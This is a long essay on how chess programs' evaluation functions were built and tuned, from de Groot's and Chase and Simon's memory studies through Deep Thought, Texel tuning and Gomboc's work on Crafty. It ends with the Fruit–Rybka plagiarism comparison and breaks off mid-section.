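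In a second experiment, de Groot tested how much players take in at a glance. He used 16 positions from fairly obscure master games and showed most of them for 2 to 10 seconds. There were only four subjects, including de Groot. Players earned points mainly for putting pieces on the right squares. Over the 14 positions he scored, Euwe and de Groot each earned 93 percent of the points, a former champion of Utrecht earned 68 percent, and a weaker player earned 51 percent.

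The players' comments are more informative than their scores. After five seconds with one position, Euwe placed all 22 pieces correctly, partly by reasoning. He remembered that the black king was completely shut in and concluded that the piece on f7 had to be a knight. His first impression was that Black's position was "awfully rotten". Then he counted the pieces, found that Black had two extra, and eventually decided that Black was winning, though he said he wouldn't have dared to say so a minute earlier. The former Utrecht champion thought material was equal and White was better.

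Another position mistakenly had a black pawn where a bishop should have been. De Groot, the subject this time, felt that a bishop was missing and tried to work out where it must be. He remembered that only one piece was attacking his d4 pawn, which ruled out squares from which the bishop would also have attacked it, and that Black could castle, which ruled out f8. He apparently remembered what the pieces could do better than where they stood. A list of features such as "isolated pawn" or "rook on an open file" captures only some of these relations.

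In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Carnegie Mellon psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon tested whether masters simply have better memories. A master, a strong amateur and a beginner each looked at positions for five seconds and then rebuilt them. In middlegames with 24 to 26 pieces, the master, Hans Berliner, who later described the blemish effect, placed about 16 correctly on the first attempt, compared with 8 for the amateur and 4 for the beginner. When the experimenters arranged the pieces randomly, Berliner's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

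Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember groups of pieces, which they called chunks. They treated a pause of more than two seconds between pieces as the boundary between chunks. In 14 positions, Berliner recalled 77 chunks of at least two pieces. Of these, 47 included a pawn chain, and 17 fitted none of the three main types (pawn chains, castled kings and clusters of pieces of one colour). He wasn't simply remembering famous games, since he recognised four of nine positions from a puzzle book and recalled those only slightly better than the others (83 percent against 79 percent).

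Later work changed some of the details. In the original experiment, each player rebuilt only four random positions from memory, too few to reveal a small difference. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) cites newer experiments in which stronger players had a slight advantage on random boards. The original experiment also underestimated the size of chunks, partly because players could hold only so many pieces in one hand. In *Expert Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon repeated the experiment on a computer and found much larger chunks, with averages of up to 17 pieces among masters and grandmasters. The usual estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks.

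None of this shows how masters evaluate a position, since someone could remember a group of pawns perfectly and still not know whether it is weak. But if each pattern also has a judgement attached to it, the estimate suggests why hand-crafting evaluation functions was so slow. Quinlan (1986) reports in *Induction of Decision Trees* that interviews with experts typically produced only a few rules per person per day. At five a day and 250 working days a year, 50,000 rules would take 40 years. The real figure could be much lower, because a chunk is not the same as a rule and one rule may cover many chunks, but even a tenth of it would mean four years of interviews.

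### Quinlan's rook against knight

The computer scientist Ross Quinlan tried to avoid the interviews by having a program find the rules. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, had set him a problem with only four pieces, a king and rook against a king and knight. The program had to decide whether the side with the knight was lost within a fixed number of plies, using only features of the position and without trying out any moves.

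Quinlan's program, ID3, learned from positions with known answers. It built a decision tree, which is a series of questions that leads to a verdict. To choose each question, it measured how uncertain the answer was. If a group contains p lost positions and n that are not lost, and a = p/(p + n) and b = n/(p + n), the uncertainty in bits is

I = −a log₂ a − b log₂ b

The uncertainty is 1 when the group is evenly divided and 0 when all the positions have the same answer. The program picks the question that reduces the average uncertainty most, then repeats the process within each resulting group.

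Suppose there are eight positions, and four of them are lost, so the uncertainty is 1. One question divides them into two groups of four, with three lost positions in one group and one in the other. Each group then has an uncertainty of 0.81, so the gain is 0.19. Another question separates two lost positions from the other six, of which two are lost. The average uncertainty falls to (6/8) × 0.92 = 0.69, a gain of 0.31, so the program uses this question first.

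With this approach Quinlan obtained correct and very fast rules for positions lost within two plies and within three. But a person still had to supply the questions. If two positions had the same answers to every question but only one was lost, no decision tree could separate them, and someone had to think of another question. Quinlan thought finding the questions was worth automating too, and by 1983 he had begun preliminary work on it.

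An endgame with only a few pieces is far simpler than judging space in a middlegame, and a computer can work out the correct answer for every position. Even a complete set of answers doesn't guarantee usable rules. *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving* (Guid, 2010) describes how John Roycroft, an expert on composed endgames, tried to learn the ending of two bishops against a knight from a complete table of correct play. The table had shown that the bishops can usually force a win, although players had long considered the ending a draw. After a year's work, Roycroft still could not reliably win against the table's defence.

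### Arguing about bad bishops

There is no such table for middlegames, so researchers have to rely on the opinions of strong players. In 2008 Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Jana Krivec, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko did this for one concept, the bad bishop. A bishop is bad if its own side's pawns stand on squares of its colour and restrict its movement. The group wanted a program that could point out bad bishops when commenting on a game. The chess experts in the group were Guid, a master, and Krivec, a woman grandmaster.

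Guid explains that the two experts first tried to write the rule themselves, using features from Crafty, Hyatt's successor to Cray Blitz. They called a bishop bad if more than a certain number of its side's pawns were on its colour and it attacked fewer than a certain number of squares. They set these limits separately for different numbers of pawns. They tested the rule on 200 middlegame positions in which Black had one bishop. The experts considered 80 of the bishops bad and 120 not bad, and their rule agreed with them in only 59 percent of cases.

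A program that called every bishop "not bad" would have scored 60 percent. That comparison is slightly unfair to the rule, because the researchers deliberately included many bishops that it called bad, and it might have done better on a more typical set of positions. But the rule clearly mislabeled many bishops as bad, even though the same people wrote it and judged the positions.

Crafty's features counted all pawns on the bishop's colour equally. In one of Guid's examples, Black has a bad bishop on c8 behind pawns on e6 and d5. If those pawns stood on g6 and h7 instead, the count would be the same, but they would no longer block the bishop.

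The researchers then asked experts to explain specific positions instead. A program learned rules from the 200 positions and picked one that its rules got wrong. An expert could give a reason, propose a new feature or decide that the original verdict had been mistaken. The program then learned new rules and looked for another error.

In the first problem position, the experts explained that Black had many pawns on the bishop's colour and that the central pawns restricted the bishop most. They turned this into a table of penalties, with 24 points for a pawn on d5, 16 for one on e6 and 2 for one on a6.

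Later, an expert explained that another bishop was bad because it could reach only one square. The program then showed a counterexample, a position in which a bishop had little mobility but the experts had not called it bad. The expert compared the two and noticed that the bishop in the counterexample had no pawns of its own colour in front of it, so he or she added a condition about such pawns to the explanation. Programmers already knew a similar exception. Chessprogramming wiki's *Bad Bishop* notes that a bad bishop is less of a liability outside its pawn chain, so some programs penalise it only if it cannot easily move forward.

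After 14 rounds the experts had added six features, and the program had seven rules. The researchers also tried ordinary learning methods with and without the new features:

| Method | Agreement using Crafty's features | Agreement with the new features |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' own rule | 59% | not tested |
| Decision tree | 71% | 85% |
| Logistic regression | 80% | 89% |
| Rule learning | 73% | 91% |
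| Rule learning with the experts' arguments | not tested | 94% |

Most of the improvement came from the features, which raised the accuracy of ordinary rule learning from 73 to 91 percent. Using the experts' arguments directly added another 3 points, or six positions out of 200. But the experts might not have thought of these features without making the arguments. They had found it hard to write a general rule because they had to consider everything that might be relevant, whereas for a single position they only had to say what mattered there.

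The Deep Blue team worked similarly. In Scientific American, Campbell recalled sitting down with the grandmasters after they had found a weakness and trying to articulate what it was. Friedel might have got further with Browne if he had asked which squares were unimportant, then shown him a position where similar squares mattered.

The 94 percent figure is probably too high. The researchers tested each set of rules on positions the program had not learned from, but the experts had designed the features while looking at positions from the same set of 200. The experts could also change their verdicts along the way, so the score measures agreement with the revised opinions of two players, and a third player might have disagreed with both.

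The rules also don't include the number of points to deduct for a bad bishop. Guid noted that a playing program would still need this weight, and that computing such complex features might take too much time from the search. The experts also didn't entirely avoid having to judge the whole position, because their definition of a bad bishop required that exchanging or improving it would noticeably change the evaluation.

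### Tacit knowledge, patterns or old calculations

Grandmasters may have been unable to state what they knew as rules because the knowledge is tacit. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell, as when they recognise a face without being able to say how. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, applied a similar idea to chess and argued that experts respond to the whole situation without following rules, even unconscious ones. If this is right, the reasons a grandmaster gives are often reconstructions, and rules based on them will keep missing cases. The example of Browne and Euwe fits this view well, since their verdict still held after Friedel disproved their reason for it.

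The bad-bishop study counts against the strongest version of this view. The experts could not state a good general rule, but 14 rounds of questions produced one that usually matched their judgments. Dreyfus could have replied that the program copied the experts' verdicts without capturing how they reached them. That may be true, but an evaluation function only has to reproduce the verdicts. Researchers later found some human chess concepts in neural networks that had been given no rules about those concepts. Friedel mentions that MacHack, an early MIT program, once beat Dreyfus at chess, but this is weaker evidence because a program can win by search without containing what a master knows.

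It is also unclear how much of the knowledge the experts already had. In a later project, Guid and colleagues used a similar method, along with a table of perfect play, to write instructions for checkmating with a bishop and knight. At the start, their expert could not have given such precise instructions and was unaware of some of the concepts they came to include. The questions may therefore have helped experts discover rules as well as express what they already knew.

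Simon's explanation is that masters have an ordinary memory but know a very large number of patterns. They could describe each pattern if shown it, but they can't list tens of thousands on request. This predicts that masters will judge familiar kinds of positions quickly, lose much of their advantage on random boards, and find it easier to explain examples than to write general rules. The recall experiments support the second prediction, and the bad-bishop study supports the third. Gobet and Simon also cite a study in which players tended to choose a familiar way to checkmate even when a shorter but unusual one existed.

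The psychologist Dennis Holding thought this explanation gave too little weight to search. In a 1982 experiment he ran with Robert Reynolds, stronger players were no better at remembering random positions but were better at finding good moves in them. Gobet and Simon replied that players also recognise patterns in each position they imagine while looking ahead, so a memory test on the position they start from can't settle the matter. This is plausible, since a few sensible moves can turn a strange position into a more normal one. But it makes the theory harder to test, because its supporters can then attribute success at calculation to pattern recognition too.

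A third possibility is that judgement is partly the remembered result of calculation. A player may once have worked out why a bishop behind certain pawns was bad, and years later remember the verdict but not the moves that led to it. Chase and Simon suggested something like this when they wrote that practice turns slow, conscious reasoning into fast, unconscious perception. This would explain why Browne and Euwe were sure of the verdict but vague about the reason. If so, players should often be able to recover their reasons by analysing the position again, and a program that searches deeply enough should need fewer positional rules.

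Some evidence supports the last prediction. Guid describes a variation on his bad-bishop position in which Black can free the bishop by pushing a pawn from e6 to e5. Crafty's crude features can't properly describe what is wrong with the bishop, but their values improve after the pawn moves and the bishop comes out, so they help the search find the right plan. But Deep Thought 2 still needed a special rule for bishops of opposite colours, despite its deep search. Roycroft's year with the endgame table also suggests that correct calculations don't help a person develop good judgement unless the results form patterns that a person can recognise.

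This explanation is compatible with Simon's, because players could remember patterns and base some of their judgements of those patterns on old calculations. The recall experiments can't show where the judgements came from. Testing this would require following players for years to see whether they could later judge at a glance the positions they had once analysed.

Strong players are much better at judging particular positions than at giving general rules or weights, and each move they choose records one of those judgements. A programmer could therefore collect thousands of their moves and look for weights that make a program choose the same moves.

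## Fitting the weights to master games instead of guessing them

In 1988, the team behind Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, fitted about 100 parameters of the machine's evaluation function to 868 grandmaster games. Murray Campbell had written the function and guessed the first value of each parameter. The fitting replaced his guesses, but people still chose the features.

The general idea was about 20 years old. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Automated Tuning*, Arthur Samuel used it in the second version of his checkers program, which he described in 1967. For each feature, Samuel counted how often some other move scored higher than the one an expert had played. Thomas Nitsche applied the idea to chess in 1982, and Tony Marsland extended it in 1985.

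### Deep Thought's 868 games

Suppose someone could supply the correct score for every position. The team could then choose the weights that minimise

error = Σ (correct score − program's score)²

This is the method of least squares. When the program's score is a weighted sum of features, the method gives one linear equation for each weight, and a computer can easily solve 100 equations with 100 unknowns. But nobody could supply the correct scores, because a grandmaster's move shows only that the player thought it better than the alternatives, not that the position is worth, say, +0.3.

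The team therefore made its own target scores, using only the winners' moves and skipping the opening. For every legal move in each position, Deep Thought ran a three-ply search followed by a quiescence search, and recorded the features of the position at the end of the best line. The tuning program then raised the score of the grandmaster's move and lowered the others slightly, because adding points alone had made all the scores creep upwards. With 20 legal moves, for example, it might add 19 points to the grandmaster's move and take one point from each of the rest, which leaves the average unchanged. The program then solved for the weights whose scores came closest to these targets, and repeated the process with the new weights.

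Some of the guesswork moved from the weights to the tuning method. The team had to decide how large each correction should be. A bad misjudgement might deserve a large correction, but it might also mean that the evaluation function lacked the relevant concept, and then a large correction would only spoil the other weights. The team tried several formulas and chose between them largely by trial and error. It also ignored any move that changed the score by more than half a pawn, assuming that tactics were involved.

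The tuned program matched more grandmaster moves and played slightly better, but more erratically. The scores of good and bad moves had become closer, so the team added another correction to keep them apart. The best weights usually appeared after 10 to 15 rounds, while agreement with the grandmasters kept rising until round 20 or 30. Gomboc (2004), in *Tuning Evaluation Functions by Maximizing Concordance*, quotes the team's conclusion that greater agreement was "not really the same thing" as stronger play.

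Fitting could also reveal patterns that nobody had programmed. When the team let the tuning program change whole tables, the bonus for advancing a pawn became steeper near the centre of the board and levelled off towards the far end. Campbell recognised some known chess principles in the new tables. But 868 games contained too few examples of the rarer features, and the team found it better not to tune every parameter at once.

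Anantharaman (1997), a member of the team, later measured the gain with a software version of Deep Thought. Tuning from scratch took about a week and reached 98 percent of the evaluation function's performance. Tuning from the best existing weights added 34 rating points. The program played 500-game matches against a fixed opponent, so if each version played one match, the standard error of the difference is about 18 points. The gain is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 34 points.

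Jonathan Schaeffer and Paul Lu tried the method without success in 1990 on Chinook, a checkers program, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki.

### Comparison training

Gerald Tesauro, best known for programs that learned backgammon, found a more direct way to learn from the preferences shown by experts' moves. In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1988), he showed a neural network two possible backgammon positions at a time and trained it to pick the one the expert preferred. This worked much better than his earlier approach, with much smaller networks.

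Tesauro published a version for chess in 2001. Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, give its formula. For each alternative to the expert's move, let x be the score after the expert's move minus the score after the alternative, with a short search behind both scores. The loss, which measures how badly the program disagrees with the expert, is

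loss = (1 − σ(R(x)))², where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

R(x) is x when x is negative and cx when x is positive, with c greater than 1. The loss is close to 1 when the program scores the alternative much higher than the expert's move, and close to 0 when it scores the expert's move much higher. Training adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the sum of this loss over all alternatives in all positions.

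Take two features from Shannon's formula, with his weights of 0.1 for each legal move and −0.5 for an isolated pawn. Suppose an expert accepts an isolated pawn in return for four extra legal moves, and the alternative does neither. Then

x = 4 × 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.1

so the program prefers the alternative. The loss is 0.276, and its slope is −0.262, which means that raising x reduces the loss. Each weight changes by the step size, times 0.262, times the difference in its feature. With a step size of 0.01:

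- the mobility weight rises by 0.01 × 0.262 × 4 ≈ 0.0105, to 0.1105
- the isolated-pawn penalty falls by 0.01 × 0.262 × 1 ≈ 0.0026, to 0.4974

Now x is about −0.056. The program still prefers the alternative, but after two more updates it would choose the expert's move. By then the mobility weight has risen by about 30 percent and the pawn penalty has fallen by less than 2 percent. The mobility weight changes more because the positions differ by four legal moves but only one pawn, not because the expert thinks mobility is undervalued. The error may be in the pawn penalty. One comparison can't settle this, but thousands of comparisons with different combinations of the two features may.

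The shape of the loss also affects how strongly each disagreement changes the weights. Marsland's 1985 method used the squared gap whenever the program preferred the alternative. The table compares the effect of a single disagreement under each method, with scores in pawns and c set to 5 for illustration.

| Expert's move minus alternative | Pull in comparison training | Pull with a squared gap |
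|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.01 | 10 |
| −1 | 0.29 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 0.26 | 0.2 |
| +1 | almost 0 | 0 |

A gap of five pawns usually means that the expert saw a combination that the short search missed. If training minimizes the squared gap, that one position adjusts the weights as much as 50 positions with a gap of a tenth of a pawn. In comparison training it has almost no effect, and the weights are fitted mainly to close decisions, where adjusting them could plausibly change the decision.

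### Deep Blue's two tools

The Deep Blue team set most of its weights by hand, but Campbell and colleagues describe two automatic tools that helped. The team used one to find "noisy" features by adjusting selected weights step by step and looking for any that did not settle on a value.

A weight can fail to settle because its feature covers positions that have little in common. Suppose a knight on d5 should earn a bonus of 30 points if no pawn can drive it away and 0 otherwise. A single weight for both cases will rise after a run of one kind of position and fall after a run of the other, and no value is right for both. A person has to add the missing condition to the feature. Tuning the weights can therefore also show where the features are wrong, much as the program in the bad-bishop study picked out positions for the experts to explain.

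The other tool was Tesauro's comparison training, which the team applied to king safety. The team found that it had consistently set the weights for the pawns sheltering the king too low. This led to the late increase that pushed some penalties past the chip's limit in the first game of 1997. Gomboc writes that later analysis confirmed that the change was important.

A programmer studying lost games could easily miss this kind of error, because a weight that is always somewhat too low may contribute a little to many bad decisions without being the obvious cause of any of them.

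It is less clear how automatic the correction was. Hoki and Kaneko point out that Tesauro adjusted fewer than 200 weights with his method, and that he did not explain the procedure for Deep Blue or say whether the new values came directly from it.

### Learning from results

A program can also learn without any expert moves. KnightCap, a chess program from the Australian National University, learned from its own games on the internet in 1998. In *KnightCap*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver set every weight in the program's evaluation function to zero except the piece values. After 308 games in three days, its rating had risen from 1650 to 2150, roughly from the level of a good club player to that of a master. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95 percent against them.

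KnightCap used temporal difference learning, which treats each score as a prediction of the result and corrects it when later predictions differ. Suppose that +1 means a win and −1 a loss, and that KnightCap's predictions on three successive moves are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.5. The changes are −0.1 and −0.6. The method charges the first prediction with the whole of the next change and a fraction of the later ones. If the fraction is 0.7, the error is

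−0.1 + 0.7 × (−0.6) = −0.52

The first prediction was too optimistic, so the method lowers the weights of the features that raised it. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the last prediction. Earlier programs had applied the method to the positions on the board, but KnightCap applied it to the positions at the end of the best line its search found, because those were the ones its evaluation function had scored.

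Baxter and colleagues thought a main reason for KnightCap's success was that it played other opponents instead of itself. As it improved, it met stronger opponents, who exposed new weaknesses. Starting with sensible piece values also helped.

The 500-point gain is the difference between learned positional weights and none at all, so it doesn't show that the learned weights were better than a good programmer's. KnightCap later reached 2575 on another server, but Hoki and Kaneko note that strong human players there had ratings above 3000. Hoki and Kaneko concluded in 2014 that no published learning method had matched the best hand-crafted evaluation functions in chess.

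Texel tuning, which Peter Österlund introduced for his engine Texel at about that time, also learns from results but needs no new games while it runs. The programmer collects a large number of positions from finished games and labels each one with the result R, which is 1 for a white win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The program scores each position with a quiescence search, giving q centipawns, and converts that into an expected result. The aim is to minimise the average of

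(R − 1 / (1 + 10^(−Kq/400)))²

This is the Elo curve with centipawns in place of rating points, and K is a constant that fits the program's scores to the curve. If K is 1, a score of +100 predicts a result of 0.64. The error is then 0.13 if White won, 0.02 if the game was drawn and 0.41 if White lost. The tuning program changes a weight by one point, recalculates the average error over all the positions and keeps the change if the average falls. It then moves to the next weight, and repeats the cycle until no change lowers the average.

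The main advantage of Texel tuning is that it requires playing fewer games. Testing a single small change in a match can take more than 12,000 games. In Texel tuning, every weight can be fitted to the same collection of games, and the programmer plays a match only to check the final weights.

But the labels are crude. A player may have a good position at move 20 and lose because of a blunder at move 50, and the good position is then labeled a loss. A stronger player may also win from a bad position. 3DKingdoms' *Automatic Tuning & Learning for Slow Chess Blitz Classic* describes one remedy, keeping a won position only if the program already scored the winning side at more than +1. This removes many misleading wins, but it also removes positions in which the winner really was better and the evaluation function scored the winner's position too low, which are among the most useful for improving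 the function.

Turing's objection to Slater also applies here. A fit to results will credit mobility for wins that had other causes, unless those causes are also features. Comparison training probably has less of this problem, because it compares positions that are only a few moves apart and mostly alike.

### Eleven of Crafty's weights

David Gomboc's thesis at the University of Alberta used experts' verdicts on positions instead of moves or game results. *Chess Informant*, a periodical of annotated games, marks positions with one of seven symbols, ranging from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. Gomboc collected 649,698 such positions.

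"Slightly better" has no agreed value in centipawns, so he used only the order of the verdicts. For every pair of positions, he checked whether the program and the experts ranked them the same way. His measure of agreement, Kendall's τ (tau), is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If the experts rank three positions A, B, C and the program ranks them A, C, B, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is 1/3.

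Gomboc tuned 11 weights in Hyatt's program Crafty, using a random sample of 32,768 positions. He set all 11 to 50, then repeatedly nudged each one up and down to see which way τ improved. At intervals the tuned program played 400 games against Crafty with Hyatt's own weights:

| Rounds of tuning | Score against Hyatt's weights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 6.9% |
| 200 | 35.0% |
| 300 | 51.0% |
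| 400 | 50.1% |
| 500 | 44.6% |
| 600 | 49.5% |

After 300 rounds, the automatic weights equalled ones that Hyatt had refined over years of play. A 400-game match has a standard error of about 14 Elo points, so "equalled" means within about 30 points. The tuning also kept much of Hyatt's work, because six of the 11 weights each scaled a whole group of terms, such as those for pawn structure, without changing the balance he had set within the group.

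When the tuning started from Hyatt's values instead of 50, agreement with the experts rose from 0.42 to 0.51, but the program played worse, scoring 34 percent in one 60-game match and 42.5 percent in the next. The general king-safety factor had almost quadrupled, and another factor, which set the balance between the two kings, had more than tripled in size. Together they made the program guard its own king very carefully and disregard the safety of its opponent's.

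Gomboc blamed the sample. The experts had judged White to be winning in 154,902 positions but Black in only 79,192, so the tuning could improve agreement on the common verdicts by worsening it on the rare ones. Annotators also tend to give a verdict in a player's favour just after that player has moved. In almost all the positions that were winning for White, it was Black's turn, so a program could learn to associate having the move with being worse. A new sample with equal numbers for each verdict and each side to move solved the problem. Since it corrected both imbalances at once, and Gomboc also shortened the searches, the experiment doesn't show which imbalance caused the problem. The new weights were again only about as good as Hyatt's.

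### What the experts' choices contain

Experts calculate as well as judge, and their moves and verdicts don't show which they were doing. Gomboc measured Crafty's agreement with the *Informant* verdicts at different search depths, keeping the weights the same. Agreement rose from 0.21 after one ply to 0.50 after four and 0.64 after ten. Search could therefore find much of what the experts had recorded.

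When the weights are fitted using shallow searches, they also have to account for what the master calculated beyond the search's depth. If a master gives up a knight for an attack that wins six moves later, a three-ply search counts the lost knight but doesn't reach the win. The fit may then lower the value of knights or raise the value of attacking chances in every position. Deep Thought's team got better weights when it tuned with deeper searches, but three plies was the most it could manage, while the machine searched at least nine in play.

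Deep Thought's half-pawn limit and Tesauro's flattened loss both reduce the damage from tactics by discounting large disagreements. But some large disagreements are about judgement. Strong players sometimes give up a rook for a bishop, a loss of two points on Shannon's scale, because they expect the bishop to be more useful for the rest of the game. A method that discounts all large disagreements will learn little from these decisions.

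Fitting also can't supply a missing feature. Suppose an extra pawn in the endgame is worth 1.0, but only 0.2 when the bishops are of opposite colours, which happens in one ending out of ten. If a program can't recognise such bishops, its best weight is the average, 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. That is slightly too low for nine endings and far too high for the tenth, and fitting to more games would only bring the weight closer to 0.92.

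Gomboc suspected something similar when Crafty's bonus for a rook behind a passed pawn, which players consider an important feature, fell from 40 points to 18. He thought that such a rook usually helps a little and occasionally decides the game. A small general bonus would then work better alongside a second feature for the special cases, which someone would still have to define.

Experts may also be right about a position and still be a poor guide for a particular program. Crafty's penalty for blocked pawns fell by a third during the tuning, since masters don't consider blocked positions bad in themselves. But Hyatt had included the penalty because Crafty played such positions badly against people, as Cray Blitz had against Levy. Gomboc's matches could not reveal any harm from reducing it, because both versions had the same weakness. Gomboc would have preferred to accept the losses and add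 features that helped the program play blocked positions, which is a better long-term solution but much harder.

According to SuperSummary's study guide to Brian Christian's 2020 book *The Alignment Problem*, Christian discusses Deep Blue in a chapter on whether machines that imitate people can surpass them, and links its training to that of AlphaGo, the Go program DeepMind introduced in 2015. The comparison is loose, since people set most of Deep Blue's weights, and Christian explained in 80,000 Hours' *#92* that AlphaGo imitated human games to decide which moves to consider but learned to score positions largely for itself.

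The strongest evidence that closer agreement can produce stronger play comes from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. Hoki and Kaneko improved on comparison training by limiting the weights to a sensible range and changing them only in small steps. In their experiments, playing strength rose as the loss fell. They fitted about 40 million weights this way, and their program Bonanza won the 2013 world computer championship in shogi. Hoki and Kaneko still chose the kinds of feature, mainly piece values and tables for where the pieces stood. But they no longer had to decide which of the millions of combinations in those tables mattered, because the fit gave each one its own weight.

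## Fruit, Rybka and what nine evaluation functions had in common

Fitting can replace a programmer's guesses about weights, but someone still has to decide what counts as a doubled pawn or an open file. If chess knowledge determined those choices, programmers working separately would write similar evaluation functions. A dispute over whether Rybka had copied Fruit led to an unusually detailed comparison of evaluation functions, which gives some idea of how much choice programmers have.

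Fruit, written by Fabien Letouzey, came second in the 2005 world computer championship, and Letouzey published the source code of version 2.1 that year. That December, Vasik Rajlich, an international master, released Rybka 1.0 Beta. Later versions of Rybka won four world championships in a row. In *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*, van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues quote Rajlich as saying that he went through Fruit's code "forwards and backwards and took many things". He nevertheless described Rybka's evaluation as very original.

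In 2011, Letouzey and other programmers complained to the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), which runs the championship. Mark Watkins, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, compared the evaluation functions for the ICGA's investigation.

### How Watkins scored the overlap

Rajlich had not published Rybka's source code, so the investigators had to work from the program's machine code. Fruit and Rybka also stored the board differently, so even a rule taken straight from Fruit would have needed new code in Rybka. Watkins therefore compared what each program's evaluation function measured. He included Fruit 2.1, Rybka 1.0 Beta, the later Rybka 2.3.2a and six other programs: Crafty, Phalanx, Pepito, Faile, RESP and EXchess.

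In *Quantifying Evaluation Features*, his plan for the comparison, Watkins proposed scoring each pair of programs from 0 to 1 on every feature. A pair would get 1 if both programs used the feature under the same conditions, and usually about 0.5 if they shared little more than its name. He left out anything that all programs did in much the same way, such as counting material.

The name of an evaluation term, such as "doubled pawns", gives little information about how a program calculates it. Suppose the penalty is 10 points. A program that penalises every pawn on the file deducts 20 points for two pawns and 30 for three, while one that penalises only the front pawn deducts 10 in both cases. Crafty looked up the penalty in a list by the number of pawns on the file, so its programmer could set any penalty for three pawns.

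To get a percentage for a pair, Watkins added up the scores in both directions. In his example, one program has 37 features and scores 13.5 against the other, which has 23 features and scores 7.2:

overlap = (13.5 + 7.2) / (37 + 23) = 34.5%

Fruit and Rybka 1.0 Beta overlapped by about 74 percent, and Fruit and the later Rybka by about 64 percent. Søren Riis, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London and a moderator of Rybka's online forum, reported these figures in *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part three)* (2012). He asked why an overlap of 40 to 44 percent was acceptable but overlaps of about 64 and 74 percent were not.

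### Shared names, different rules

Chris Whittington, a programmer who defended Rajlich, analysed the same scores differently. For each feature in a program, he took the score of its closest match in any of the other programs, then averaged these scores. Watkins, who posted under the name BB+, discussed the figures in the forum thread *The Evidence against Rybka*. The programs other than the later Rybka used 47 features between them.

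| Program | Number of features | Average closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Faile | 14 | 0.67 |
| RESP | 24 | 0.65 |
| EXchess | 24 | 0.64 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 29 | 0.81 |
| Rybka 1.0 Beta | 32 | 0.76 |
| Crafty | 35 | 0.58 |
| Pepito | 38 | 0.60 |
| Phalanx | 40 | 0.54 |

Apart from Fruit and Rybka, the programs averaged 0.61. If each feature had matched only in name, the average would have been about 0.5. So a programmer could usually find the same concept in someone else's program, but often not the same rule. The average doesn't show variation between features, a few of which may match exactly and others not at all. It would also rise if Whittington added more programs, because each feature would have more chances of a close match.

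Whittington argued that all the programs shared a great deal, so no single one deserved the blame. Watkins replied that Fruit and Rybka stood out even by this measure.

### Passed pawns, rooks and kings

Fruit and Rybka scored some features differently. In *A Critical Analysis of the Four Parts of Riis* (2013), Watkins describes how each handled a passed pawn. Fruit gave a bonus if the square directly in front of the pawn was empty and the pawn could safely move there. Rybka checked the whole path to the far end of the board and gave separate bonuses if no piece of the pawn's own side stood in the way, if no enemy piece did, and if the pawn could safely advance.

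Suppose White has a passed pawn on d5, the square d6 is empty and safe, and a black knight is on d7. Fruit gives its full bonus because it checks only d6. Rybka gives two of its three bonuses. If White's own knight is on d6 instead, Fruit gives nothing, but Rybka still gives a bonus for the absence of enemy pieces. Watkins scored this overlap at 0.3.

He gave higher scores to the rules for rooks, 0.7 for open files and 0.6 for semi-open ones, although Fruit checked the whole file for pawns and Rybka checked only the squares in front of the rook. With a white rook on a3, a white pawn on a2 and a black pawn on a6, Rybka gave the semi-open bonus and Fruit did not. If the rook reached a8, behind the black pawn, Rybka treated the file as open. Deep Blue had used another definition, which gave half the value for a rook behind a pawn that could lever.

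The programmers disagreed about whether Rybka's rule was good. In the thread *FIDE Rules on ICGA*, Whittington argued that it helped the rook get behind the enemy pawns, as a strong player would want. Hyatt tried it in Crafty and Fruit and found that it made both weaker, putting the loss at 25 Elo points. Hyatt suspected that Rajlich had made a mistake when converting Fruit's rule to a different board representation. But Rybka may have had other features or weights that made the rule useful, and Hyatt had not yet tested Rybka without the rule.

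Rybka's numbers for these files were also unusual. In code that Ed Schröder, who wrote the program Rebel, posted in the discussion, a semi-open file added 64 units in the opening and 256 in the endgame, while an open file added 971 in the opening and only 172 in the endgame. A chess player seems unlikely to have chosen these figures by hand, and they probably came from the automatic tuning program that Rajlich said he had used.

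King safety was much more alike. Both programs counted the pieces attacking squares around the enemy king, added a value for each type of piece and multiplied the total by a weight that depended on the number of attackers:

danger = w(n) × (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

In an invented example, a queen counts 4, a rook counts 2, and the weight is 0 for one attacker and 0.5 for two. A queen attacking alone scores nothing, while a queen and rook together score 0.5 × 6 = 3. This captures the idea that an attack needs more than one piece, but a programmer could express the same idea in many other ways. Deep Blue, for example, calculated three separate king-safety scores. Van den Herik and colleagues list the attack calculation as identical in Fruit and Rybka. However, Watkins, writing as BB+ in *Thoughts on Fruit=Rybka EVAL*, thought the two programs were not very comparable in how they evaluated the pawns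 sheltering the king.

### Whether doubled pawns matter at all

Some programmers even disagreed about the concepts. Shannon deducted half a pawn for a doubled pawn, but Schröder had no such penalty in Rebel's table of pawn scores because he had never found a good reason for one. Rajlich told Riis that he had tried to avoid features that overlapped. A doubled pawn is bad partly because it weakens the king's shelter or makes it harder to create a passed pawn, so he preferred to score those problems directly, though he later decided that this approach was wrong.

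Rajlich's description was only partly right for Rybka 1.0 Beta. Like Fruit, it gave each feature one value for the opening and another for the endgame, then mixed them according to the pieces left:

score = (opening × (256 − phase) + endgame × phase) / 256

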